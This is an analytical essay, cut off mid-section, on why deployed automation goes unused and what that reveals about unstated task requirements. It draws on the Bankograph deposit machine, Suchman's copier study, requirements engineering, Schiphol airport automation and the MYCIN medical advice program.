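# What Low Uptake of Deployed Automation Reveals About Hidden Task Requirements

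## What counts as low uptake, and three explanations of one unused bank machine

Organisations often install an automated system that does what its designers built it to do, and then find that its intended users ignore it, work around it or return to the old method. The designers may have misunderstood the task, the users may have misjudged a good machine, or the money, equipment and habits that the machine depended on may not yet have been in place. Use is low in all three cases, so it is hard to tell from a low figure alone which explanation applies. Writers have given all three explanations for the failure of the Bankograph, a deposit machine that a New York bank tried around 1960 and removed after about six months.

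### A deposit machine in a bank lobby

Luther Simjian developed the Bankograph while running Reflectone Electronics, a maker of military training equipment. According to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*, First National City Bank (now Citibank) put the machine in several branch lobbies in 1960 so that customers could deposit cash or cheques, or pay a utility bill, without a teller. A camera inside photographed each note and coin on 16mm film with the date and time, and after about 30 seconds the customer received a strip of prints as a receipt. The machine could not pay out cash. By the same account, it was not burglarproof, so the bank ran it only during banking hours, when tellers were at work in the same branch.

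According to Lemelson-MIT's *Luther Simjian*, the bank reported little demand after a six-month trial. The same biography quotes Simjian as writing that the only users seemed to be "a small number of prostitutes and gamblers" who preferred not to face a teller. Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!* reports only that Simjian "supposedly said" this. The remark came from a disappointed seller, has reached most readers second-hand, and includes no count of customers or deposits.

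The dates are uncertain too. Lemelson-MIT says Simjian registered patents for the machine from 1939, but Bátiz-Lazo and Reid (2008), in *Evidence from the Patent Record on the Development of Cash Dispensing Technology*, trace that year to an apparent typographical error. They found a patent that Simjian filed in April 1959 and press notices of the New York trial in 1961. IBM's *The ATM* cites a New York Times report of April 1960 on the invention. The record doesn't support a more precise date than "around 1960".

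Accounts also differ on what the customer took away. *The Cash Machine Is Blue And Green* (Smith, 2023) quotes a 1961 newspaper item in which the machine returns a stamped receipt at once and photographs the deposit as the customer walks off, leaving bank employees to check the bundles when convenient. The difference matters because a strip of photographs is evidence of which notes went in, while a stamp on a slip the customer filled out shows little more than that a deposit took place.

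Simjian's patent, *Depository machine combined with image recording means* (Google Patents), describes a design closer to the newspaper's version. The depositor lists the cheques, notes and coins on a two-part slip and pushes it into a slot, where the machine stamps it with a transaction number, the date and the time. The depositor then tears the slip in two, puts one copy back in the slot, lays the other under the stack of notes and cheques, places the stack in a hopper with a weight on top, and starts the feed. Belts carry the items past a microfilm camera one at a time. Coins go through a separate door to a counter. The machine then prints the number of items and the coin total on the remaining copy, which serves as the receipt. It does not add up the notes and cheques, so the receipt shows the customer's own figures for those.

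### Three readings of the failure

One explanation is that the design missed a requirement. In a patent filing that Smith quotes, Simjian complains that banks keep short hours and close on many holidays, Saturdays and Sundays. Yet customers could use his machine only while the tellers were working, so it did not solve that problem. Smith attributes the failure mainly to the lack of cash withdrawals, and later habits support him. When Invention & Technology described American cash machines in the 1990s, withdrawals made up 66 per cent of transactions and deposits 16 per cent. The lack of withdrawals does not directly explain why a customer who had come in to make a deposit ignored the machine. The most likely reason is that some customers wanted to do both. Somebody who wanted to pay in a wage cheque and leave with some of it in cash had to queue for a teller anyway, so the machine saved no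 time.

The inventor already knew that customers needed cash. The 1959 filing, available on Google Patents as *Subscriber controlled apparatus*, is for a machine that takes a cheque and pays out $10 bills. The machine installed in the lobby did not dispense cash. Any claim that its failure "revealed" this need has to account for the earlier filing.

IBM's history attributes the low uptake to distrust, reporting that few customers "were willing to trust their money to a robot". Later machines drew similar complaints. According to Smithsonian magazine, a Detroit artist told the New York Times in 1977 of being suspicious of the machines and said several friends had lost cards to them. The lost cards show the weakness of this explanation, because customers misjudge a machine only if it is reliable, and nobody has published an error rate for the Bankograph. There is also some evidence that Americans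 of the period would hand money to a machine. In the patent, Simjian notes that postage machines in many post office lobbies already had a coin counter of the kind the Bankograph could use. A few coins for stamps are a smaller risk than a week's takings, so this evidence weakens the distrust explanation without refuting it.

The remaining possibility is that the machine came too early. The 1959 design had no link to the bank's records, so it could not look up a balance. The customer's punched card carried a strip with a division for each day of the month, and the machine notched it to prevent a second withdrawal on the same day. A rotating drum held the codes of customers whose privileges the bank had withdrawn, and a photoelectric cell compared each card with them. IBM developed the magnetic stripe for bank cards in the 1960s, but its cash dispenser for Lloyds Bank, which sent the customer's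 details to a computer for checking, did not follow until 1972. The historian Bernardo Bátiz-Lazo estimates that cash machines took ten to twenty years from their introduction in 1967 to become mainstream. Smith adds that the timing was also bad for Reflectone, which was in the middle of a merger during the trial.

The timing argument does not fully explain why the machine in the lobby went unused, though, because taking a deposit required no link to the bank's computer. Staff could count the money and credit the account later. In 1960 the bank lacked the technology to pay money out safely by machine. Timing therefore explains why the bank did not install a better machine, and the missing function explains why customers had little use for the one it did install. These two explanations are compatible, but distrust competes with both. A longer trial with better records might have tested it.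 If customers were wrongly nervous, those who tried the machine and later saw the right sum in their accounts should have come back, and use should have climbed as word spread. If the machine saved them nothing, they would have tried it once and gone back to the teller.

### Uptake, abandonment and the specification

Uptake is the number of times people use a deployed system, divided by the number of times they could have used it. Most of the difficulty is in counting the second number. In an invented example, 1,000 customers enter a bank lobby in a week, 400 of them have something to deposit, and 40 use the deposit machine. Uptake is 40 out of 400, or 10 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 visitors gives 4 per cent, which mixes customers' reluctance to use the machine with its inability to do what the other 600 came for. Those 600 are worth reporting separately, because they show how much of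 the customers' business the machine could not handle.

Counting people instead of occasions causes a different error. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a proposal for measuring how companies take up AI tools, gives the example of a Microsoft dashboard that counts an employee as an active user after a single deliberate action in 28 days. It also cites monitoring data from the workforce-analytics firm ActivTrak in which 57 per cent of AI users spent less than 1 per cent of their working hours in AI tools. A company can therefore report that most of its staff use a system even when they don't use it on nearly every occasion it might help.

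A system is abandoned when its owner withdraws it or its users return to the old way of working. The bank abandoned the Bankograph, but the customers who never used it did not. Owners and users make these decisions for different reasons. Owners weigh use against cost, so they may withdraw a moderately popular machine if it is expensive to run. In the mid-1980s IBM sold a bank machine that paid out exact change to the penny, but soon dropped the coins because the feature was costly and rarely used. Owners also keep machines that the public dislikes. Smithsonian magazine describes the early cash dispensers as clunky, unreliable and not very popular, and explains that British banks persisted partly because the unions were pressing them to close on Saturdays. Whether an owner withdraws a machine or keeps it for a long time is therefore weak evidence of whether it suited its users.

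Compulsion also makes usage figures harder to interpret. An employer can order staff to open a program, and a shop can remove its staffed tills. Use then rises whether or not the system suits the work, and signs of trouble appear instead in workarounds (unofficial ways of getting the job done despite the system) or in results that people produce and then disregard. Inducements have a similar but milder effect. In the 1970s some American banks gave out coupons for ice cream and hamburgers with their cards, and others paid employees 25 to 75 cents for each customer they persuaded to try the machine. The resulting transactions count towards the total but are little guide to whether customers would have come back unprompted.

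A task specification is the written or coded statement of what a system must do, including the measure for judging it. The nearest surviving equivalent for the Bankograph is its patent, although a patent exists to protect an invention, and the installed machine may have differed from the drawings. The aims Simjian lists in the patent concern the record of each deposit, which was to include a stamped slip, a photograph of every item and a timed account of what the depositor did. The design serves those aims thoroughly, but it gives the depositor no reason to prefer the machine to a teller, who would count the money on the spot and do most of the work with slips, stacks and weights.

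That gap is a hidden requirement, a condition the system must meet to be useful in practice but that the task specification does not state. A requirement can be hidden in this sense even when people know about it. Simjian knew that customers wanted access outside banking hours, and the patent allows for a coin door built like a night depository, but none of the listed aims made success depend on that access.

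The term "hidden requirement" needs a limit, because otherwise anyone could explain any failure by adding a condition such as "customers must trust it" after the event. Mistaken distrust would then count as a fault in the specification. The two explanations stay distinct only if hidden requirements are conditions on what the machine does and where and when it does it, such as its functions, hours, speed and error rate. If a machine meets those conditions and people still refuse it, the mistake is theirs. Some cases are borderline, such as a receipt that lets a customer prove what went into the slot, which is a feature of the machine but mainly serves to earn trust.

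### Where the users drop out

A single uptake figure does not show where people gave up. One way to find out is to track each occasion for using the system through four stages: the person knows of the system, can reach it, opens it and acts on what it offers. For a deposit machine, opening means starting a transaction and acting means completing it. For advice software, acting means following the advice. Each stage's share is the fraction of occasions that pass it, counting only those that passed the stage before. Uptake is the product of the four shares.

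Suppose there are 1,000 occasions on which a person could use a system. The person knows of the system on 600 of them, and it is within reach on 70 per cent of those, or 420. The person opens it on half of these, which leaves 210, and acts on its output on 40 per cent of those, which leaves 84. Uptake is therefore 8.4 per cent (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084), although no single stage has a rate below 40 per cent. Even if everyone who opened the system acted on its output, uptake would reach only 21 per cent, so a team that spent its whole budget on better output would still miss about four occasions in five.

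Quite different patterns give the same total. All the shares below are invented.

| Main point of loss | Know of it | Can reach it | Open it | Act on it | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all stages | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 8.4% |
| Awareness | 0.115 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.4% |
| Access | 0.90 | 0.115 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.4% |
| Opening | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.115 | 0.90 | 8.4% |
| Acting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.115 | 8.4% |

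Low awareness suggests poor publicity or training and does not show whether the machine is any good. If people know about the machine but cannot use it, the lobby may be locked, the terminal may be too far away, or they may not have a card. Banks deliberately restricted access to early cash dispensers. British customers had to apply in advance for vouchers or punched cards, as Bátiz-Lazo notes, and some American banks offered certain customers no card at all. Access problems may also come from a requirement that nobody wrote down, or from an owner who would not pay for more machines. People who know about a system and can reach it but still do not open it have judged it before seeing what it does. They may distrust it, or they may have worked out correctly that it will not save them any trouble.

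The last stage is the hardest to interpret. A user who reads a piece of advice and sets it aside may be right or wrong to do so, and the count is the same either way. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the advice was correct in the cases where people declined it. Finding the stage where uptake is lost therefore narrows the list of possible causes but doesn't show which of the remaining ones is responsible. Even this requires a count at every stage, and medical studies of advice software seldom report uptake at all.

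Young applies a similar idea to whole workforces, with five stages called Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed. These describe how a group of employees changes its habits over weeks, whereas the four stages above describe a single occasion. In both cases, you can't tell from a low usage figure which stage failed, and different failures call for different responses. Young's software distinguished a healthy group from groups with five kinds of failure, but only in artificial populations built to contain those failures. Young also proposes thresholds between the stages, which still need testing against real deployments.

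Multiplying the shares describes past uptake well but is a risky way to forecast it, because the people who open a system voluntarily tend to be those who expect something from it. In the invented case, suppose an employer orders everyone within reach of the system to open it, so that the third share rises from 0.5 to 1. If the newcomers acted on it as often as the volunteers, uptake would double from 8.4 to 16.8 per cent. If only one newcomer in ten did, the share acting would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and uptake would reach just 10.5 per cent.

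## The view that unused machines expose requirements nobody wrote down

Some writers hold that when people ignore a machine that works, the task was usually described incompletely. They think such omissions are normal, because people who do a job well rarely know everything that makes it go well, so they cannot tell a designer. When those people refuse to use the machine, the designer learns something that interviews had not revealed.

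*If We Build It, They Will Come*, a 1994 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by the information-systems researchers Markus and Keil, makes this case in business terms. Companies usually blame an unused system on awkward software or on line managers who did too little to get staff to use it. Markus and Keil add a third cause, the poor design of the business process around the system, and argue that in extreme cases no amount of managerial effort can get people to use it. They write that such systems fall short "because use is not built in".

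### Knowledge that skilled people cannot state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that skilled people use but cannot readily state. Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He had set out much of the argument in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist, for example, knows how to make the muscular movements that keep a bicycle balanced, but cannot list them and may even have a wrong theory of them.

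Polanyi explained it by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small details. Focusing on those details spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses. A designer who asks experts to describe their work is therefore asking about details they have to ignore while doing it.

The same holds for recognition. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked similarly. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

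Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. A task specification that is good enough for an apprentice may therefore be useless to a programmer, because the apprentice can work out what is missing on the job and a conventional program cannot.

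Polanyi's argument has limits. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this helps in training, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. Tacit knowledge also does not put a task beyond machines, since software can learn to recognise faces from examples without anyone listing the features. But somebody still has to write down what counts as doing the job well, and by Polanyi's argument that description will be incomplete too.

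### What the photocopier's sensors missed

Xerox ran into the problem of incomplete instructions with its own copiers. According to Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, the copiers had many functions, but customers could work only three or four of them, and rival machines offered the same ones. Longer instructions risked overwhelming people, and someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead fitted a large copier with a computer-based "expert help system" that displayed instructions step by step.

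Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 Xerox research report that became a book in 1987, records what happened when people tried a copier with a help system. Her interest began with a complaint from the field that an earlier version, without the help system, was "too complicated", which puzzled the designers. She watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and became convinced that the complaint was true, but she was as confused as they were about the cause. She therefore videotaped first-time users of the new system doing tasks that had caused trouble before. Many worked in pairs, because two people sharing a job tell each other what they think is going on. She divided each transcript into four columns: what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, the actions it could detect, what it displayed, and the designer's reason for that display.

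The help system began by asking about the job, such as whether the original was a bound book. The program used the answers to choose a procedure, which it displayed screen by screen. The last instruction on each screen called for an action that the sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next screen. After each change, the program checked the procedure backwards from its final step until it found a condition that the user had not yet met. This often worked well. For example, two users who restarted a job to shrink the pages went straight to the "Start" instruction because the cover was still closed over their document.

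In other cases the same method misled people. One screen told users to slide the "document cover" to the left over the page, but several people closed the whole unit containing the cover. The sensors registered a closed unit, so the program displayed the earlier instruction to open it. People expect a new instruction to mean that the last step succeeded, and one pair concluded that they must have done the step correctly, although one of them admitted, "I just banged it down". They did not notice at first that they were repeating the same steps.

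Another pair asked for five copies of a bound document and got one sheet. The machine was working correctly, because the procedure starts by making a single loose master copy, but the users thought they had made a mistake and found no remedy on the screen. A third pair made a mistake without noticing. They wanted four copies of a document with several pages but loaded only the first page. Four copies of that page came out, as they expected. When they replaced the first page with the second, the screen displayed an instruction to remove the original from the feeder, and the job stopped.

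Suchman argued that the designers had given the program access to users' behavior only "through a key-hole". A person standing beside the copier could have heard one user ask whether it had made four copies of the first page, and would have known at once what was wrong. Useful help depended on what the user was trying to do at that moment, which no sensor measured. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her later remark that the system "had such a limited access to what people were actually doing".

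Suchman's tapes show where people had trouble more precisely than usage figures could, but they aren't evidence about uptake. Her subjects had agreed to use the copier, she chose tasks known to be hard, and she did not report how often each kind of trouble occurred. Some of the trouble would also fade with practice. Suchman thought that becoming proficient included learning that the system responds only to actions, never to a user saying that a step is done.

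### Bad records that served the clinic well

People can also neglect a system they understand perfectly. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described such a case in a 1967 chapter, "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records". He and his colleagues were studying how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose its patients, and found that the patients' folders lacked much of the information the study required.

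Garfinkel attributed the gaps to practical reasons rather than carelessness. Staff had to spend time filling in forms whose value depended on questions that might never come up. They also wrote their notes for colleagues who knew the patients and the clinic's routines well enough to understand a hint. In a dispute, the folder could help show that the clinic had dealt properly with the patient. Garfinkel contrasted this use, as the record of a therapeutic contract, with a statistician's need for a complete set of facts, which the folders met poorly.

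A designer who saw only the empty boxes might make every box compulsory. The staff would then have to enter something in each, and the folders would be fuller but no more reliable. Clinicians elsewhere have worked around the mismatch by keeping unofficial "ghost charts" for needs that the official record does not meet. Garfinkel's case complicates Suchman's because the requirement that the forms failed to meet belonged to the researchers, so one has to ask who needs a condition before calling it a hidden requirement.

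### Two places where a requirement can hide

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a compact notation for these failures, which comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The paper divides the subject into the machine and its environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Requirements, R, are conditions that people want to be true in the environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, treated a specification, S, as a restricted kind of requirement, one that programmers can build the machine from without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain assumptions, K, are what the designers take to be true of the place of use.

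Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation between the three as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that its left side is enough to prove its right side, so if the machine behaves as S describes and K is true, then R must hold. Zave summed up the paper's lesson about requirements by saying that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

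In an invented example of a hospital alarm, R is that a nurse learns within one minute when a patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level. S is that the device sends a message to the nurse's pager within ten seconds of a low reading. K is that the sensor on the patient's finger gives a low reading whenever the oxygen is low, and that the nurse carries a working pager and reads each message within 50 seconds. S and K together guarantee R, but S alone does not, because it describes only readings and messages.

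Suppose the hospital installs the alarm in a basement ward where pagers get no signal. The device passes every test of S, and the reasoning from S and K to R is still valid, but K is false, so the nurse never gets the message. The hidden requirement is that the alarm must work without a pager signal. In Suchman's study, the false assumption was that a user who had done the last thing on a screen had understood and done everything else on it.

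Suppose the signal is good, but each of 20 patients' sensors slips and gives a false low reading once an hour. The nurse then gets a message every three minutes on average. The alarm still satisfies R, which sets no limit on false messages. Checking S and K against R will not find this omission, because the proof is sound, so someone has to ask whether R describes what the ward needs.

Heath and Luff (2009) open *Documents and professional practice* with a passage on rules by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart wrote that people who try to regulate conduct in advance are handicapped because they don't know all the facts that will arise and have not fully settled what they want. Not knowing the facts produces errors in K, and unsettled aims leave gaps in R.

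The two can also interact. Nurses who get a message every three minutes will probably stop reading them, and then the assumption about prompt reading is false as well. Most specifications contain a similar assumption about uptake, usually unstated, so low uptake nearly always means that something in K was false. The formula helps show where a design went wrong, but not why uptake was low. If the alarm were accurate and the nurses wrongly distrusted it, the same part of K would fail, even though S and R might both be correct.

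### Automation at Schiphol airport

Gomez-Beldarrain, Verma and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of gap at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in work that looked well suited to automation. For *Why does Automation Adoption in Organizations Remain a Fallacy?*, they interviewed 16 people working on five projects: self-driving buses, boarding bridges that dock themselves, baggage robots, robot mowers and automatic snow clearing. The projects are part of a 30-year programme to make the airside, the restricted area where aircraft move and park, fully autonomous by 2050. Airside work follows strict standard procedures, and one interviewee thought it should be "relatively easy to automate". When they wrote the paper, none of the five systems was ready for daily use.

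Some of the trouble came from assumptions about where the machines would work. According to one interviewee, suppliers reason that a driverless vehicle that works in a warehouse will work in an airport too. Warehouses tend to be clean, while baggage halls are dusty and often have torn labels and pieces of luggage lying about, which such vehicles handle badly. Other assumptions were about people. The bus project needed someone on board to start the vehicle and step in if there was danger, and it gave this job to existing bus drivers aged about 60 to 65. They wanted to drive it like a normal bus, and the project gave up on the arrangement.

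The interviews also support explanations other than hidden requirements. Teams waited a long time for permits to test equipment, and some of the products were still immature. Testing a boarding bridge also takes an aircraft stand out of service at an airport that has few to spare. These problems of cost and time could have delayed even a well-specified system. The interviewees ran, advised or supplied the projects, so the study reports the drivers' and baggage handlers' objections mostly at second hand. Because the systems were not yet in regular service, the study can show which requirements came to light in trials but gives no figure for uptake.

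### What specifications tend to leave out

There is no standard list of the requirements that specifications most often omit, and nobody appears to have counted such omissions across many systems. The seven kinds below are this report's own grouping, based on the cases above and on failures in medicine, retail and customer service, and other writers might divide them differently.

- Advice has to arrive at the right moment and without extra work. Doctors get little from a good recommendation that comes after they have decided, or that requires them to type in facts already on the chart. The usual example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections and never entered routine use.
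- The user has to recognise the need. Schiphol clears snow with volunteers from its offices, who may drive for ten hours a year and need training every year. A driver who turns badly can knock out 20 or 30 lamps. The airport has good reasons to automate the job, but the volunteers enjoy it.
- Someone has to answer for the result. An interviewee at Schiphol expected refuelling to stay manual because the person who fuels an aircraft is responsible for it, and asked who would be responsible if there were no operator.
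- There must be a way to deal with exceptions and to reach a person. When a pair of Suchman's users were stuck in the loop and selected "Help", they got an explanation of the screen in front of them, which was not their problem.
- Privacy and dignity matter, and they can work in a machine's favour. By Simjian's account, the few people who used the Bankograph liked not having to face a teller. A screen that displays a patient's reason for visiting to a waiting room would put people off.
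- The old process may have supplied information as a by-product, as when a teller's count of a deposit also gave the customer an agreed total.
- Somebody has to look after the machine. One interviewee estimated that Schiphol's robot mowers would need a dedicated person perhaps five times a week, a job that conventional mowing does not create.

### The objection from hindsight

Even if hidden requirements are limited to what a machine does and where and when it does it, an analyst examining an abandoned machine will always find one that it failed to meet. The view can therefore explain any failure, and no evidence could show it to be wrong unless it rules out some results in advance.

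After a failure, details that nobody had cared about start to look like causes. Suchman's book illustrates this with a study of science lessons for eight- and nine-year-olds. The teacher had set out two equivalent pans of water. One child failed an experiment at one pan, another succeeded at the second, and classmates began to call the second pan "luckier". Two children then raced for it. The loser had to use the other pan and succeeded anyway, but the next child preferred to wait for the lucky one.

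She also described an experiment in which Garfinkel had students ask someone they took to be a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counsellor had learnt more or had some deeper purpose. Someone interpreting an uptake log is in much the same position, because each refusal comes without a reason and it is easy to supply one that sounds sensible.

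One safeguard is to study successful systems as well as abandoned ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 per cent of abandoned systems offered no way to reach a person. If 75 per cent of successful systems also lacked this option, finding that a system lacks it raises the odds that it was abandoned by only about 7 per cent (0.80 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.07). If only 20 per cent of successful systems lacked it, the odds are four times as high. An actual comparison needs real figures, and the people who judge what each system lacked should not know which systems failed. Case studies of failures cannot provide this comparison because they leave out the successful systems.

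A more direct test is to change the machine only so that it meets the missing requirement, then see whether use rises and stays up. A lasting rise would support the view, while no change would be evidence that the requirement was not the cause. If people avoided the machine because they distrusted it, use should instead rise as they gain experience with the unaltered machine.

Evidence that doesn't depend on people's refusal to use a machine also helps identify the requirement it failed to meet. Schiphol can measure the dust in a baggage hall whether or not anyone uses the vehicles, and Suchman's tapes show the moment at which a user closed the wrong part. There is no comparable evidence for the Bankograph. If people ignored it because it didn't offer cash withdrawals, customers who came only to make a deposit should have used it more than those who also wanted cash, but no published record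 separates the two groups.

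## Medical advice programs that doctors left unused

The people who built advice programs for doctors published far more about them than anyone did about the Bankograph. These programs, known as clinical decision support, give clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. The most famous early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s. Its builders expected doctors to refuse it and stopped before putting it on a ward, so doctors never had the chance to turn it down, although it has a reputation as a good machine that they rejected.

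### How MYCIN arrived at its advice

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections, first of the blood (bacteraemia) and later of the membranes around the brain (meningitis). The choice is hard because treatment often must start before the laboratory identifies the organism. The doctor needs drugs that work against all the likely causes, but every extra drug adds side effects and a risk of further infection.

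The program's medical knowledge consisted mainly of rules of the form "if these things are true of the patient, then there is evidence for this conclusion". Each rule had a certainty factor that measured the strength of the evidence, with 1 meaning certainty. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their factors x and y as x + y(1 − x), so the second factor counted only in proportion to the doubt left by the first. For example, invented factors of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. More supporting evidence brings the total closer to 1 but never past it.

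MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working from the conclusion back to the facts. It started from the goal of choosing a treatment, found the relevant rules and checked their conditions. If other rules could establish a condition, the program tried those next. Otherwise it displayed a question, such as what the white-cell count in the spinal fluid was, or whether the patient lived in crowded conditions, which are associated with outbreaks of one type of meningitis. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the builders' 1984 book on the project, concludes that this simple method was adequate for reasoning at an expert's level.

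MYCIN's builders had the program control the conversation largely to avoid needing a computer that understood ordinary English. The chapter *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that doctors would have needed such a computer to begin by describing the patient, whereas a program that led the conversation could ask questions with one- or two-word answers. The drawback was that doctors who knew a crucial fact had to wait until the program asked for it. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, tried to let doctors volunteer information at the start, but his version never worked well enough to go into MYCIN. The builders did add smaller conveniences, such as correcting obvious spelling mistakes, accepting abbreviated answers, and giving the program's reasons when the user typed HOW or WHY.

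### A blind test against specialists

Two early trials had each produced approval ratings of about 75 per cent, but the builders could not tell whether that was good. Nobody had measured how often experts approved of one another's choices, and *The Problem of Evaluation*, also from the 1984 book, recounts that the experts knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard.

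*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten meningitis patients who were hard to diagnose, and the team compiled a detailed summary of each case. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student each wrote a prescription from each summary. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judging it considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

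| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
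| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. The prescribers' scores differed by more than chance would explain, partly because the student and the resident scored low, but MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. By the majority measure, MYCIN tied with the doctors who had treated the patients, though those doctors tended to use two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. The judges also disagreed among themselves, and in one case four chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well. On these ten difficult cases, MYCIN's advice was about as good as that of Stanford's specialists.

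Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN on cases whose facts were already on paper. On a ward, someone would first have had to decide that the case called for advice, then collect the facts and enter them. They acknowledged that they had not tested whether practising doctors would accept the program. The builders' plan for developing such systems had nine steps, with a formal test of performance fourth and a formal test of acceptability to users fifth. MYCIN stopped after the fourth, and the builders wrote that essentially no system of its kind had yet gone through the fifth.

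### Why MYCIN stayed off the wards

MYCIN's builders had evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but they believed that most doctors were satisfied with their own choices and that few would feel a need for the program's help. A doctor who did want it would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions. Many of these required laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines, but it lacked the resources, and MYCIN ran on a shared research computer, SUMEX, that could not have given hospital staff a reliable service. When SUMEX was busy, there were pauses between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour.

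MYCIN also went unused for reasons unrelated to its users. Two of the team's infectious disease experts, Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford just when the program needed to cover more infections. Funding to extend the program was hard to get because it was already large and competent. The builders had also lost enthusiasm for ward trials because they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and wanted to address them in a new system. They stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

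The builders say they could have ignored the staffing, funding and research reasons, because a ward test would have taken little extra work, and that the expected rejection was the deciding reason. There is reason to doubt that ranking, because they wrote it some years later, after moving on to ONCOCIN, a cancer-clinic program they had designed around these lessons. A team that no longer wants to run a trial also has a motive to believe it would fail.

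The practical obstacles are better established than the motives, because they were measurable facts about Stanford's computers. Up to an hour at a terminal is a long time when a patient may have meningitis, whatever the doctor thinks of computers. MYCIN needed to get the available facts for itself and answer within the time a doctor has to decide, and there is strong evidence that it failed this requirement. The claim that doctors would have ignored it for that reason rests only on its builders' forecast, since nobody offered it to doctors in ordinary practice and it therefore has no uptake figure. The team knew what was missing but did not fix it, partly because a program of that size needed more computing power than the team could realistically set aside for MYCIN alone at the time.

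### What doctors said they would demand

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the Stanford group's 1980 survey of 146 physicians about programs that would act as consultants. The doctors rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain advice highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. Taking little effort to learn or use came only ninth, at 0.35. Among the qualities of the advice itself, they rated perfect accuracy lowest, with −0.25 for never making an error in treatment and −0.45 for never making a wrong diagnosis.

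These answers are hard to reconcile with the builders' account of MYCIN. The program could already explain its reasoning, which was what the doctors rated highest, yet the builders expected doctors to reject it because of the effort and delay. Of the 17 possible effects of such programs listed in the survey, the doctors thought the least likely was less efficient use of a physician's time. Most had probably never waited for an answer from such a program, since 46 per cent reported no computing experience. Polanyi's argument about tacit knowledge would lead one to expect this sort of gap between what users ask for and what they turn out to need. The ratings for effort were also more spread out than those for explanation, so some doctors cared about effort a good deal despite the low average.

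The sample leaned towards people interested in computers. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 had replied from a group of 149 doctors linked to Stanford. The survey supports the claim that doctors said they would want reasons, which is weaker than Teach and Shortliffe's firm conclusion that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was accurate. The survey is more persuasive on access, because the doctors' second-highest demand matches an obstacle that the builders had met in practice.

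### INTERNIST-1 and the Greek Oracle

Another group, at the University of Pittsburgh, built INTERNIST-1 to help diagnose patients who might have several diseases at once, across all of internal medicine. Jack Myers, a former chair of the medical school's department of medicine, worked on it with the computer scientist Harry Pople and, from 1973, with Randolph Miller, then a medical student. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how they built the program and why they later changed course.

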